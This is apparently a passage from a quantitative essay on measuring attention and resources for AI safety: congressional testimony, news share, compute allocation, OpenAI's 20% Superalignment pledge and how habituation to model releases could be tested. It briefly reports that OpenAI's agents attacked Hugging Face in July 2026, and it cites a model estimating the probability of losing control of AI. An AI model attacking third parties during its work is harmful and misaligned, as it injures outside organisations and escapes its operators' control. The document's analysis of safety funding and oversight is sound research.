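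Congressional hearings are another measure of attention. Stanford HAI counted 5 witnesses at US congressional hearings on AI in 2017 and 102 in 2025. Academics' share of witnesses, which is measured by two-year Congress rather than by single year, fell from 26% in 2017–2018 to 15% in the Congress that began in 2025, for which the data cover only the first year.

Congress still heard more academics in 2025 than in 2017. Academics made up 15 per cent of the 102 witnesses in 2025, or about 15 people. That is three times as many as in 2017, even if all five witnesses that year were academics. For the 2017–18 Congress as a whole to have heard more than 15 academics, over 50 witnesses would have had to testify in 2018, nearly three times as many as in 2022.

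The answer reverses if the comparison starts later, with the 2023–24 Congress, because both the number and the share of academic witnesses have fallen since then. Academics made up 25% of witnesses in that Congress, and there were 131 witnesses in 2023 alone. That Congress must therefore have heard at least 33 academics, or more than 16 a year, and any witnesses in 2024 would raise the figure.

| Period | Witnesses | Academics' share | Academics heard |
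|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–18 | 5 in 2017 | 26% | 5 at most in 2017 |
| 2023–24 | 131 in 2023 | 25% | At least 33 over two years |
| 2025 | 102 | 15% | About 15 |

Academia's share of witnesses is a poor measure of attention to AI safety. The hearings covered topics from health to national security, and an academic might have testified about any of them. A safety researcher from a nonprofit would fall into Stanford HAI's "other" category, which grew from 26% to 38% of witnesses. Industry's share grew even more, from 13% to 37%. These figures also predate the incidents of 2026.

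### Why shares matter more for attention than for money

A falling share of attention is closer to a real loss than a falling share of money, because front-page space and readers' time are limited. Safety researchers don't lose a grant when a company spends another billion dollars on data centres, but a reader who spends ten minutes on an article about chip sales has ten minutes less for everything else. Suppose the number of articles on AI risk doubles while the total number of articles quadruples. If readers choose articles at random and spend the same time reading as before, they will read half as much about AI risk. Real readers don't choose at random, but articles on other topics still compete for their time.

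The sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk argued in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988) that newspapers, legislatures and other public arenas each have a carrying capacity, a limit on how many problems they can deal with at once. In their model, these capacities, rather than the number of harmful conditions in society, determine how many social problems get public recognition. Problems therefore compete for space, as do different ways of defining the same problem. AI risk's share of all news measures its competition with subjects such as war and inflation, while its share of AI news measures whether people see AI mainly as a danger or as a business opportunity.

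Limited capacity also means that attention can't keep growing at its recent rate, even if journalists and readers stay just as concerned. Another 25-fold increase from 7.70% would take AI risk to over 190% of the Wall Street Journal.

Attention may well fall after a peak, too. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described a cycle of public attention to social problems. At first, only specialists worry. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, who are confident of a quick solution. Interest declines once people realise what a solution would cost, and some grow discouraged or bored (boredom would be a form of habituation). Another problem then takes its place. But Downs expected the old problem to keep more attention than it had before the cycle, partly because the organisations set up to deal with it often survive. So if coverage of AI risk falls from its September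 2026 level, comparing it with the years before ChatGPT will show more about lasting concern than comparing it with the peak.

Later research on other issues broadly supports the idea of limited capacity. In *Capacity, Diversity, and Volatility of the Public Agenda* (1995), Maxwell McCombs and Jian-Hua Zhu used four decades of polls that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. They found that the issues people named had become more diverse and replaced one another faster, which they attributed to the combination of rising education and a limited public agenda. Monika Djerf-Pierre's *The Crowding-Out Effect* (2012), a study of thirty years of Swedish television news, found that coverage of subjects such as the economy and war could push out environmental stories.

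Related stories don't always compete, though. In another study of Swedish television, *When Attention Drives Attention* (2012), Djerf-Pierre found that coverage of one environmental issue could increase coverage of others. Business news about AI may also increase coverage of AI's risks, even while making up most of the AI news, because a newspaper that hires reporters to cover AI companies has more people who can recognise a safety story.

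## Which denominator suits which question?

A funder deciding whether a research group can finish a project needs to know how much money and staff the group has, and the size of the AI industry hardly matters. A regulator who suspects that a company neglects safety needs to compare the company's safety research with its other research.

| Question | Suitable measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
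| What can safety researchers accomplish? | Amount of money, staff or computing power | Prices rise, and the problems may get harder |
| Does safety have priority over making AI more powerful? | Ratio of safety research to capabilities research | Some research does both |
| Do people check AI systems enough? | Ratio of checks to systems in use | Some checks are far more thorough than others |
| How committed is a donor or company? | Safety's share of its own budget | A large share of a small budget buys little |

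A donor who gives half of a $10 million budget to safety is more committed to it than a company that spends 1% of a $50 billion budget, but the company spends a hundred times as much.

For oversight, the choice between an absolute and a relative measure depends on what the checks are for. Suppose a company's staff read 10,000 randomly chosen conversations a month to estimate how often its chatbot gives dangerous advice. If the true rate is 1%, their estimate will usually be within 0.2 percentage points of it, whether users had a million conversations that month or a billion, so the number of checks is the right measure. But if the staff are trying to catch every dangerous conversation, the right measure is the share of conversations checked, because 10,000 checks cover 1% of a million conversations and only 0.001% of a billion.

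### What AI companies use their computers for

Capex is a poor guide to priorities because much of it pays for serving customers. If a company builds more capacity because more people use its chatbot, the ratio of safety spending to capex falls, even though nobody has moved effort from safety to capabilities.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the companies at the centre of the safety debate (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta) probably had less than half of the world's AI computing power, or compute, at the end of 2025. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Meta used roughly half of its own to recommend posts and advertisements, according to outside estimates for mid-2025.

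The leading developers also use much of their own compute for inference, or running finished models for users. OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development (R&D) in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If the other four did the same, R&D at all five took up less than a quarter of the world's AI compute. Anthropic may devote a larger share of its compute to research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan cites company accounts in which serving paying customers makes up at most 27–38% of Anthropic's compute spending. But even if all five developers used 73% of their compute for R&D, their R&D would take up less than 37% of the world total.

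Whether safety researchers' share of compute rises or falls can depend on whether the denominator is total compute or R&D compute. Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. On that measure, OpenAI's total grew from 386,000 at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later, a factor of 4.5. Its R&D compute grew more slowly because R&D's share of the total fell. If that share fell from 65%, an invented figure, to 50%, R&D compute grew by a factor of 3.5. If safety researchers' compute had quadrupled over the same period, it would have fallen 11% relative to total compute but risen 15% relative to R&D compute.

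The cost of a released model's final training run is too narrow a denominator for comparing safety and capabilities resources. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training of models it released. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. A safety team with $100 million of compute would have 2% of all R&D compute, but would appear to have a fifth as much as capabilities if someone counted only final training.

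Safety's share of research compute better suits questions about priorities. Gan cites a share of about 6% for Anthropic, but that figure covers a single week in 2026.

### The case for absolute measures

Researchers can reuse a result at little cost. Suppose that a reliable test for deception in AI models costs $50 million to invent and $1 million for each company to adopt. The total is $60 million for ten companies and $70 million for twenty, so doubling the number of companies raises the cost by only 17%. Safety spending could therefore grow much more slowly than the industry without leaving any company less protected.

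Some problems also take a fixed amount of work, just as a mathematical proof is the same length however many data centres exist. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues argue in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) that problems such as supervising AI systems and understanding their inner workings need dedicated research, and that training bigger models won't solve them. If they are right, the number of good researchers working on a problem is more informative than their ratio to the world's chips.

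This argument assumes that companies share their results and adopt one another's. When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in 2023, it promised to share its work on aligning superhuman AI widely, but AI companies now keep much of their research private. If five companies each have to invent the same test, the cost rises with the number of companies after all.

It also assumes that old solutions keep working. Bengio and colleagues point out that larger models are harder to interpret and that some kinds of unreliable behaviour get worse as models grow. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) predicted that existing alignment methods would fail for systems much smarter than people, because those methods rely on human supervision. If old safety methods fail on each new generation of models, researchers have to spend the $50 million again each time, and a company that releases new generations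 twice as often needs twice the safety budget.

### The case for relative measures

Even when a problem needs a fixed amount of work, researchers have to finish it before someone builds the system that makes it dangerous. Let W be the work needed to make that system safe and K the work needed to build it, both in researcher-years. With S safety researchers and A capabilities researchers, safety takes W / S years and the system takes K / A years. Safety finishes first if

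W / S < K / A, or equivalently S / A > W / K

The ratio of safety researchers to capabilities researchers therefore determines whether the safety work is finished before the system is built. Suppose W is 3,000 researcher-years and K is 30,000, so the ratio has to be above 0.1 for safety to finish first. With 1,000 safety researchers and 5,000 capabilities researchers, the safety work takes three years and the system takes six. If the number of safety researchers then doubles while the number of capabilities researchers grows fivefold, the safety work takes only 1.5 years, but that is too late because the system takes 1.2. The absolute number of safety researchers is enough to tell whether the work will be done in time only if the deadline is fixed as well as the amount of work.

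The example assumes that five times as many researchers work five times as fast. The speedup is probably smaller, because researchers duplicate one another's work and run short of good ideas. If speed instead grows with the square root of staff, the same hiring cuts the time needed for safety work from 3 years to 2.1 and the time to build the system from 6 years to 2.7. The safety work then finishes before the system is built, even though the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers has fallen just as far.

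Gan's model of an AI company relies more on relative measures. In the baseline, capabilities research gets 50% of the company's compute, safety research 5% and customers 45%, while total compute doubles every six months. Gan assumes that the speed of safety learning depends on safety's share of compute, not the amount. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share. Raising the share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by ½(√2 − 1), or about a fifth.

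If learning depended on the amount of compute, safety researchers with a 5% share would get the same improvement by waiting six months, because the total compute would double and so would their 5%. Gan's assumption makes sense if experiments on each new model have to grow along with the company's compute, but less sense for research on small models. The paper doesn't estimate the relationship from data on real safety research, so it can't settle which measure is better.

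Testing is a simpler reason to use a ratio. If companies release twice as many models and each needs the same tests, evaluators have twice as much work. This assumes that evaluators can't automate the extra tests or infer much about one model from another's results.

Safety groups also compete with AI companies for people and chips. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, fifty times what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety. If spending on that scale drives up prices, safety researchers can do less with the same money. But it drives up prices only when supply can't keep up with demand, which is a reason to look at prices directly.

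### What a grant can buy

Purchasing power is an amount of money divided by the price of what it buys. It belongs alongside absolute and relative measures because a safety budget can grow and still pay for fewer researchers, whatever happens to the rest of the AI industry.

McAleese assumed that an employee at OpenAI or Anthropic costs $600,000 a year. At that rate, a $1 million grant pays for one researcher for about 20 months. Independent researchers and academics usually cost much less. Denain and Wu assume that an hour on an advanced AI chip costs $1.50 to $3.00, so the same grant would rent between 38 and 76 chips for a year.

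The prices of researchers and computation can move in opposite directions. Epoch AI reports that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If the cost of a researcher rose by 25% in a year, a grant of fixed size would buy 20% fewer researchers but about 30% more computation. The 25% is hypothetical, but Meta's enormous pay offers to leading researchers in 2025 suggest fierce competition for them.

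In May 2026, however, Epoch AI found that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% that year, most likely because OpenAI and Anthropic were buying so much compute. The last row of the table combines this increase with the usual improvement in chips.

| What a fixed grant of $1 million buys | First year | Next year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers employed for a year, if their cost rises 25% | 1.67 | 1.33 | −20% |
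| Computation, if chips become 30% more cost-effective | 100 | 130 | +30% |
| Computation, if rental prices also rise 30% | 100 | 100 | None |

A group that couldn't switch to newer chips would get 23% less computation. So the familiar idea that people get more expensive while computation gets cheaper may have been wrong for 2026, at least for groups that rent chips.

Higher prices probably did not cancel out the recent growth in funding. Coefficient's commitments more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, so they could pay for more researchers unless the cost per researcher also more than doubled.

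Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the largest models grows by a factor of four to five each year. If a grant buys 30% more computation while these training runs get four times as large, the fraction of a run that it could pay for falls by about two-thirds (1.3 / 4 = 0.33). A researcher who wants to train a model comparable to the latest one can then do much less than before, although one studying small models can do more.

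### Should safety get a fixed percentage?

Bengio and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use, which they described as comparable to spending on capabilities. At a third, safety would get only half as much as capabilities if all the rest went to capabilities. The description fits only if a good part of the rest goes to something else.

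A third of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 would have cost about $1.7 billion, roughly ten times what Coefficient committed to AI safety that year. Anthropic would have to increase safety's share of its research compute more than fivefold, from the 6% that Gan cites, to reach a third. Both comparisons are rough because the one-third target applies to whole budgets, including salaries, and covers areas such as reducing bias that a narrower definition of safety would exclude.

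A minimum share for safety wouldn't necessarily slow the development of more powerful AI, since a company could take the compute from its customers rather than from capabilities research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the government could set minimum shares for both external customers and safety research. If those were 50% and 20%, for example, capabilities research could use at most 30%. Requiring companies to use all their compute for external customers would effectively pause the development of more powerful models.

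Gan compares two sources of compute for more safety research. Taking compute from customers reduces their service but doesn't delay capabilities. Taking it from capabilities research gives safety researchers more time before each advance, but also delays better models for customers. In the baseline, compute taken from customers could raise safety's share from 5% to about 15%. If the company concentrates the additional safety work early in the period, the probability of losing control of AI falls from 75% to 51%. These results come from a scenario built on the AI Futures Project's judgements about risk, so they are useful for comparing policies but aren't forecasts.

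One objection to fixed percentages is that companies can meet them by relabelling research as safety work, with little change in the research itself. Gan acknowledges that outsiders find it harder to distinguish safety research from capabilities research than to measure a company's compute.

The right percentage may also change over time. IFP, a think tank, suggests specifying which kinds of automated AI research would pose severe risks and moving resources to safety or to wider use of AI only once a threshold is crossed. Gan's results favour spending more on safety early, relative to what customers get, because knowledge gained early reduces all later risks. A company that waits for IFP's threshold may start too late if safety research takes years to produce results, but a high percentage today would waste resources if researchers can't learn much until dangerous systems exist.

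Gan does find some support for fixed percentages. Among the rules tested, a constant share chosen before anyone knows how well safety research works does almost as well as one chosen afterwards, except when safety research also speeds up capabilities. That same overlap makes relabelling easy.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to dedicate 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to aligning superhuman AI over the next four years. That amount was fixed while the company's total compute kept growing, although people often describe the pledge as a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. If total compute triples every year, the pledged amount quickly shrinks as a share of it.

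| Years since the pledge | Total compute | Pledged compute | Pledged share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 1 | 300 | 20 | 6.7% |
| 2 | 900 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 3 | 2,700 | 20 | 0.7% |

Tripling is a realistic assumption. Epoch AI reports that the electrical power of OpenAI's data centres rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Computing power grew faster, because newer chips do more with the same electricity. A fifth of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2023 equalled 5.3% of its compute at the end of 2024 and 1.2% at the end of 2025. The pledge could have covered less compute than this, since it came in July, or more, if "secured" included chips ordered but not yet received.

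The pledge was also vague about timing. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) quotes a source who said OpenAI never told the Superalignment team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or very little until the last. With a base of 100 units, 20% a year adds up to 80 units of compute used for a year, and 5% a year adds up to 20. If compute tripled annually, OpenAI would have at least 2,700 units in the fourth year, so it could provide nothing for three years and then deliver all 80 by using no more than 3% of its compute.

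The team apparently got far less than 20%. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn that it never came close to that share of the compute secured by July 2023, and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. Two years later, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker that four people who had worked on or closely with the team put its resources at 1–2% of the company's compute. A researcher adds, in the passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. Team members believed the company was saving better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

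Growth in total compute can't explain the whole shortfall. The team lasted about ten months, and if compute was tripling annually, it would have grown 2.5-fold in that time. By the end, 2% of the company's compute would have equaled 5% of the original base. That would satisfy the pledge if it meant 5% a year, but it is only a quarter of the pledged amount if it meant 20%.

In a 2024 letter published by Senator Schatz's office, five US senators asked OpenAI what steps it was taking to dedicate the pledged 20% of its computing resources to safety research or, if it wasn't doing so, what percentage it did dedicate. OpenAI replied that it would keep its promise of 20% for safety-related research over multiple years, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. Sam Altman, its chief executive, then described the commitment in a post quoted by NDTV as at least 20% of "the computing resources" for safety efforts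 across the whole company.

Altman's wording left out the fixed base, which made the pledge sound larger, but it also broadened what could count towards it. OpenAI had said in the original announcement that it expected many teams to contribute, so it had never reserved all the compute for Superalignment. But it reserved the 20% for aligning superhuman AI and described that work as additional to making products like ChatGPT safer. If product safety also counts, OpenAI could reach 20% without giving any more compute to aligning superhuman AI. The four years end in July 2027, and outsiders won't be able to check whether OpenAI kept its promise without published figures for both the base and the compute used.

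OpenAI disclosed another 20% figure in August 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company's new safeguards add about 20% to the compute cost of the work they cover. For every $100 of covered work, OpenAI spends about another $20 on monitoring, or 16.7% of the new total. Unlike the pledged compute, this amount grows with the covered work. But according to Fortune (2026), the 20% is an average for "aspects of training". If those aspects used a tenth of OpenAI's compute, monitoring would add only 2% to the company's total, and that 2% would not necessarily pay for any research on aligning superhuman AI.

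## Can either measure show that people have become habituated?

Neither measure alone can show that people have become habituated. Safety resources can shrink every year relative to AI investment even if people respond to each advance as strongly as they did to the last, and they can grow in absolute terms even if the response weakens. A test for habituation has to compare people's responses to successive jumps in AI capability. The closest studies measure bond yields, news coverage and opinions of chatbots rather than safety resources. The best evidence on safety funding is Coefficient Giving's account of why it now gives more, which counts against habituation in that one funder.

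### What counts as habituation

Rankin and colleagues published a definition of habituation in 2009 as a decline in a behavioural response that results from repeated stimulation and doesn't involve tired muscles or senses that have adapted or tired. For example, someone who moves next to a railway line soon stops noticing the trains. *Habituation to pain*, a review of pain research, uses the 2009 definition. Thompson and Spencer drew up the first list of habituation's characteristics in *Psychological Review* in 1966.

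Florida State University's *Characteristics of Habituation*, a course handout, gives five items from the 1966 list. The response usually falls along a negative exponential curve, so most of the drop comes early. It tends to recover if the stimulus stops for a while, and habituation is faster after each recovery. Habituation is also faster when stimuli are more frequent or weaker.

An animal may stop jumping at a noise because it has habituated, because its legs are tired, or because the noise has dulled its hearing. Experimenters can check by playing a different noise, which will make a habituated animal jump again but not a tired one.

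Both exceptions have counterparts in AI safety. A funder who is as worried as ever may lack the staff to investigate more grants, which is like having tired legs. Coefficient wrote in September 2026 that staff time was the main thing preventing it from increasing its impact. People may also fail to respond to a jump because they don't notice it. As models improve at advanced mathematics, fewer users can tell that a new one is better than the last.

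News coverage of AI turned towards risk after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so journalists could still react to something new. We would expect this whether they had habituated to model releases or hadn't habituated to anything.

Frequent releases by AI companies create conditions that favour habituation. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* predicts that an animal working for a reward available every 10 seconds will slow down more within a session than one whose reward is available every 100 seconds. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) counts 30 major releases from four AI companies between November 2022 and December 2025, or one every five to six weeks. But Thompson and Spencer's list describes simple behaviour, and a foundation that debates its strategy may not habituate in the same way.

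### What a test would need

A researcher would have to date each jump in capability, measure its size, measure the response, and estimate what would have happened without it. The strength of the response is then

strength = (resources after the jump − resources expected without it) / size of the jump

If this falls from one jump to the next, and neither a staff shortage nor a failure to notice explains the fall, people have habituated.

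Even the date of an event can be uncertain. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, but *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) dates the event to 27 January. By then, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's US App Store, and AI stocks were falling sharply. People can also respond before an event. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) notes that a betting market on GPT-5's release date began to move days before OpenAI released the model, and that information about how much better it would be had been emerging for months. A before-and-after comparison would wrongly count any early response as part of the baseline.

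The size of a jump could mean the improvement in a model's test scores, which measures capability, or the change in forecasts of when more advanced AI will arrive, which measures surprise. If everyone correctly expects a large jump, forecasts barely move when it comes, and people may stay calm because they have already responded. A researcher who used only test scores could mistake that calm for habituation.

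The estimate of what would have happened without a release matters because safety resources are growing. If safety spending rises 4% a month regardless of new models, it will be 27% higher six months after any release, even one that nobody responded to.

### Elasticity in two invented series

Yearly totals don't isolate the response to a single release, but they can show whether safety spending responds less and less as AI investment grows. The usual measure is elasticity, the percentage change in safety spending that goes with a 1% change in AI investment. For large changes, the formula uses logarithms:

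elasticity = ln(growth factor of safety spending) / ln(growth factor of AI investment)

Suppose AI investment doubles and safety spending grows by 80%. The elasticity is ln 1.8 / ln 2 = 0.85. (Dividing 80% by 100% would give 0.80, but a doubling is about 70 successive increases of 1%, and 70 increases of 0.85% add up to roughly 80%.)

All amounts in the table are index numbers that start at 100. AI investment doubles twice. Safety spending grows by 80% both times in the steady series, but by 80% and then 60% in the weakening series.

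| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI investment | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| **Steady series:** safety spending | 100 | 180 | 324 |
| Added since the year before | – | 80 | 144 |
| Ratio to AI investment | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Elasticity | – | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| **Weakening series:** safety spending | 100 | 180 | 288 |
| Added since the year before | – | 80 | 108 |
| Ratio to AI investment | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
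| Elasticity | – | 0.85 | 0.68 |

In the steady series, safety spending grows more slowly than AI investment every year, but the proportional response stays the same. If the elasticity remains at 0.85, the ratio will fall by 10% with every doubling of AI investment. In the weakening series, funders add more money in the third year than in the second, so they could truthfully announce a record increase even though the elasticity has fallen by a fifth.

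Habituation would lower the elasticity of safety spending with respect to AI investment, whatever its starting level. While AI investment grows, the ratio of safety spending to AI investment rises if the elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1, so the ratio can rise even as the response weakens. For example, if AI investment doubled twice, with an elasticity of 1.5 for the first doubling and 1.2 for the second, safety spending would go from 100 to 283 to 650, and the ratio would rise by 62%.

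The opposite may have happened with Coefficient. If OpenAI's revenue is near $70 billion, the ratio of Coefficient's commitments to that revenue fell in 2025 and will fall again in 2026. But while revenue grew by a factor of about 3.3 in 2025 and 3.5 in 2026, commitments grew by a factor of 2.09 and then a forecast 2.85. The elasticity of commitments with respect to revenue therefore rises from about 0.61 to 0.84, so Coefficient would be responding more strongly to OpenAI's growth even as the ratio falls.

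### Is a constant percentage a constant response?

Measured by elasticity, a response is constant if the same percentage growth in AI always brings the same percentage growth in safety, which is a questionable standard for a young field. At the three leading machine-learning conferences, the elasticity of safety papers to all papers fell from 4.4 in 2024 to 2.2 in 2025. Safety's share of papers still rose, and the elasticity fell largely because the number of safety papers was already much higher by 2025. The fall is therefore weak evidence that researchers were losing interest.

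A limited supply of people can also look like habituation. Suppose 10,000 researchers could be persuaded to move into safety, and each jump in capability persuades a tenth of those who haven't yet moved. Then 1,000 researchers move after the first jump, 900 after the second and 810 after the third. The response falls in both absolute and percentage terms, even though the remaining researchers are as easy to persuade as the earlier ones were. Totals can't distinguish this from habituation, but repeated interviews with the same researchers could.

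AI investment is also only a proxy for capability. If the second doubling of investment in the table raised capability half as much as the first, the weakening series would no longer show a weakening response. Safety spending would have grown by 60% after half the capability increase that had earlier produced 80% growth.

### What else could change the response

A new model can excite investors as well as worry people about safety. Suppose that after one release, safety spending rises by 10% and AI investment by 30%, so the ratio of safety spending to investment falls by 15% (1.1 / 1.3 = 0.85). A more impressive model then raises safety spending by 20% and AI investment by 60%, and the ratio falls by 25% (1.2 / 1.6 = 0.75). Someone who looked only at the ratio would conclude that concern was falling faster, even though the percentage rise in safety spending had doubled.

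Grants also arrive after the events that prompt them. Suppose a funder responds to every jump with $40 million in grants, and a researcher counts only those made within six months. If the funder starts making grants faster, the amount counted might rise from $10 million to $30 million, and its response would appear to triple with no change in concern. Coefficient has sped up. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator, and Coefficient approved its grant for the new mathematicians' institute 12 days after first speaking to the founder.

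A longer window would catch more of the slow grants, but it would also contain more releases. At the rate Andrews and Farboodi count, even a six-month window contains four or five, and a grant's date can't show which release prompted it.

Some safety donors, such as the OpenAI Foundation, get richer when AI succeeds. A donor with a $1 billion fortune might give 1% of it to AI safety. If new models double the fortune and the donor then gives 0.6%, the gift grows from $10 million to $12 million, although the share of wealth that the donor is willing to give has fallen by 40%. Total giving would rise despite the weaker response, and so would its ratio to AI investment if investment grew by less than 20%.

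Incidents and research findings also prompt responses. Coefficient made unusually large commitments in August 2026, a month after the attack on Hugging Face, but the timing doesn't show that the attack prompted them. Coefficient's post mentions the attack only to say that a researcher at Redwood helped investigate it. AI companies often publish safety test results on the day they release a model, so if concern rises that week, the timing can't show whether people reacted to the model's abilities or to the test results.

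### The danger of correlating ratios

If someone divides each year's safety grants and its number of news articles about AI risk by that year's AI investment, the two ratios can rise and fall together even if news coverage doesn't drive funding. The ratios share a denominator, so both will tend to be low in a year when AI investment is unusually high. The statistician Karl Pearson called this "spurious correlation" in 1897.

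*An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, a textbook by Udny Yule, illustrates the problem with bones. If someone measures three kinds of bone, groups the measurements at random and divides two in each group by the third, the resulting ratios will be correlated even though the bones have nothing to do with one another. Let v be the standard deviation of a quantity divided by its average, a measure of how much it varies. For unrelated grants, news articles and AI investment, the correlation between the two ratios would be approximately

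r = v_AI² / √((v_grants² + v_AI²)(v_news² + v_AI²))

If all three vary equally, r is 0.5. If AI investment varies three times as much as the other two, which is plausible in a boom, r is 0.9. (The formula is an approximation that works best when the variation is small.)

The same problem is worse in a direct test for habituation. Plotting the ratio of safety spending to AI investment against AI investment would show a downward slope even if the two were unrelated, because dividing by a larger number gives a smaller result. If they were unrelated and varied equally on a logarithmic scale, the correlation between the ratio and AI investment would be −0.71 on that scale. A researcher could mistake this slope for evidence that people respond less as AI advances.

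Kronmal (1993), in *Spurious Correlation and the Fallacy of the Ratio Standard Revisited*, shows that ratios can lead to wrong conclusions in regression, the standard method for estimating how one quantity changes with others. He recommends not using them in regression at all. A researcher can instead regress the logarithm of safety spending on the logarithm of AI investment and check whether the slope, which is the elasticity, falls over time. Yearly data since ChatGPT's release would provide only a handful of points, too few to distinguish a real decline from chance.

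### Why Coefficient says it gives more

Coefficient's post was written by the head of its grantmaking on AI safety and biosecurity, who now expects transformative AI sooner than before. The main reasons given are rapid progress in capabilities, the rise of AI agents that write code, the revenue growth of AI companies, and daily use of AI. Coefficient's grants are consistent with that explanation, since most of those above $20 million that it has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026.

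A funder that had stopped reacting to new capabilities wouldn't behave like this. The post is weaker evidence against partial habituation, because it doesn't say how much each advance changed the author's mind. Someone can shorten their forecast by two years after one model and by only six months after the next, and still be more worried than ever.

The post also gives a reason for the increase that has little to do with any particular jump in capability. Coefficient expects a wave of new philanthropic money and wants safety organisations to be large enough to use it well. It is expanding its grants for global health and farm animal welfare in anticipation of the same money. The post is also partly an advertisement for a new programme for people who want to found safety organisations, which gives the author a reason to stress urgency.

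Coefficient's grants for other causes provide a rough check on this explanation. If new AI capabilities were the main reason for the increase, AI safety grants should have grown faster than grants for causes that AI doesn't affect. The post gives figures for one other cause, biosecurity.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth factor | 2026 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $168 million | $351 million | 2.1 | Over $1 billion (forecast) | Over 2.8 |
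| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | 2.2 | Over $150 million by September | Over 2.3, with months to go |

AI safety grants grew slightly more slowly than biosecurity grants in 2025, and they may do so again in 2026. This is weak evidence that funding expanded generally rather than specifically in response to AI, because AI could help people make biological weapons, and a funder who is more worried about AI therefore has reason to spend more on both. Global health would be a better comparison, but the post doesn't include growth figures for those grants.

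Even if Coefficient's account is accurate, it describes a few professionals whose job is to follow AI closely, and the public could have lost interest over the same period.

### Event studies around model releases

An event study compares a measure just before and just after many similar events. Several research groups have run event studies of AI releases, but none of the studies described here measured safety resources.

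Andrews and Farboodi found that yields on long-term US government bonds, the annual returns investors receive for lending to the government, fell around major releases and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that a crowd of forecasters treated as good news about the rate of AI progress. Crowd forecasts like these provide the kind of measure of size that a habituation test needs.

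Björkegren repeated an earlier version of the analysis with 47 releases, including many open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In the 15 trading days after a release, yields on 30-year bonds were 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points lower if the model was closed and 0.11 to 0.15 points higher if it was open. With all the releases pooled, the effect was close to zero. Pooling could also distort a test for habituation. If companies released mostly closed models early on and more open ones later, the average response would appear to fade even if investors still responded just as strongly to each kind.

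Björkegren also found effects of similar size when he left out the 2025 releases. If investors had become much less responsive in 2025, including that year should have weakened the average effect, so this is slight evidence against habituation in the bond market. It isn't evidence about concern for safety, because a change in yields can't show whether investors expected human extinction or enormous wealth. In theory, either belief gives them less reason to save and so should raise yields.

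A release can cause a brief burst of activity or lasting growth, and as people become habituated, either response could weaken without the other. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) separates these responses in an online community for people with AI companions. Its model estimates whether a measure jumped when OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and whether the trend changed afterwards. Researchers could fit the same model to applications to safety training programmes after each major release and see whether the jumps get smaller.

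Researchers would need many releases to detect a decline in the response. Suppose the average response halves between the first 15 releases and the last 15, and the standard deviation of the responses is as large as the original average. The fall would be only 1.4 times its standard error, short of the usual threshold of about 2. Reaching that threshold would take around 64 releases in total.

### Have people stopped reacting to new models?

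Reddit users were still reacting strongly to new models in 2025. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) compared opinions before and after each release, using 668,063 posts from October 2022 to December 2025. In 2025, the share of negative posts rose by 16.0 percentage points around the release of DeepSeek R1 and 10.3 around GPT-5, and fell by 10.5 around Claude 4. R1 produced the largest negative shift in the data, and Claude 4 produced the largest positive shift.

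These reactions were mostly about the products. Many of the complaints about R1 came from people who couldn't get it to load, and many GPT-5 critics wanted the previous model back. A Reddit user could be furious about a new chatbot without thinking about AI safety. The comparison can also miss short reactions, because some shifts in opinion lasted only a few weeks, while Rahimzadeh and colleagues used windows that averaged 104 days for Google's models.

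Later releases could hardly match ChatGPT's relative effect on news coverage, even if they added more articles. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* found that the publications it covered went from an average of 132 articles on AI a month to 842, a factor of 6.4. To match that factor, another release would have had to raise coverage to about 5,400 articles a month. If it had only doubled coverage, the growth factor would have been less than a third as large, but the absolute increase would have been larger, at 842 articles a month compared with 710 after ChatGPT.

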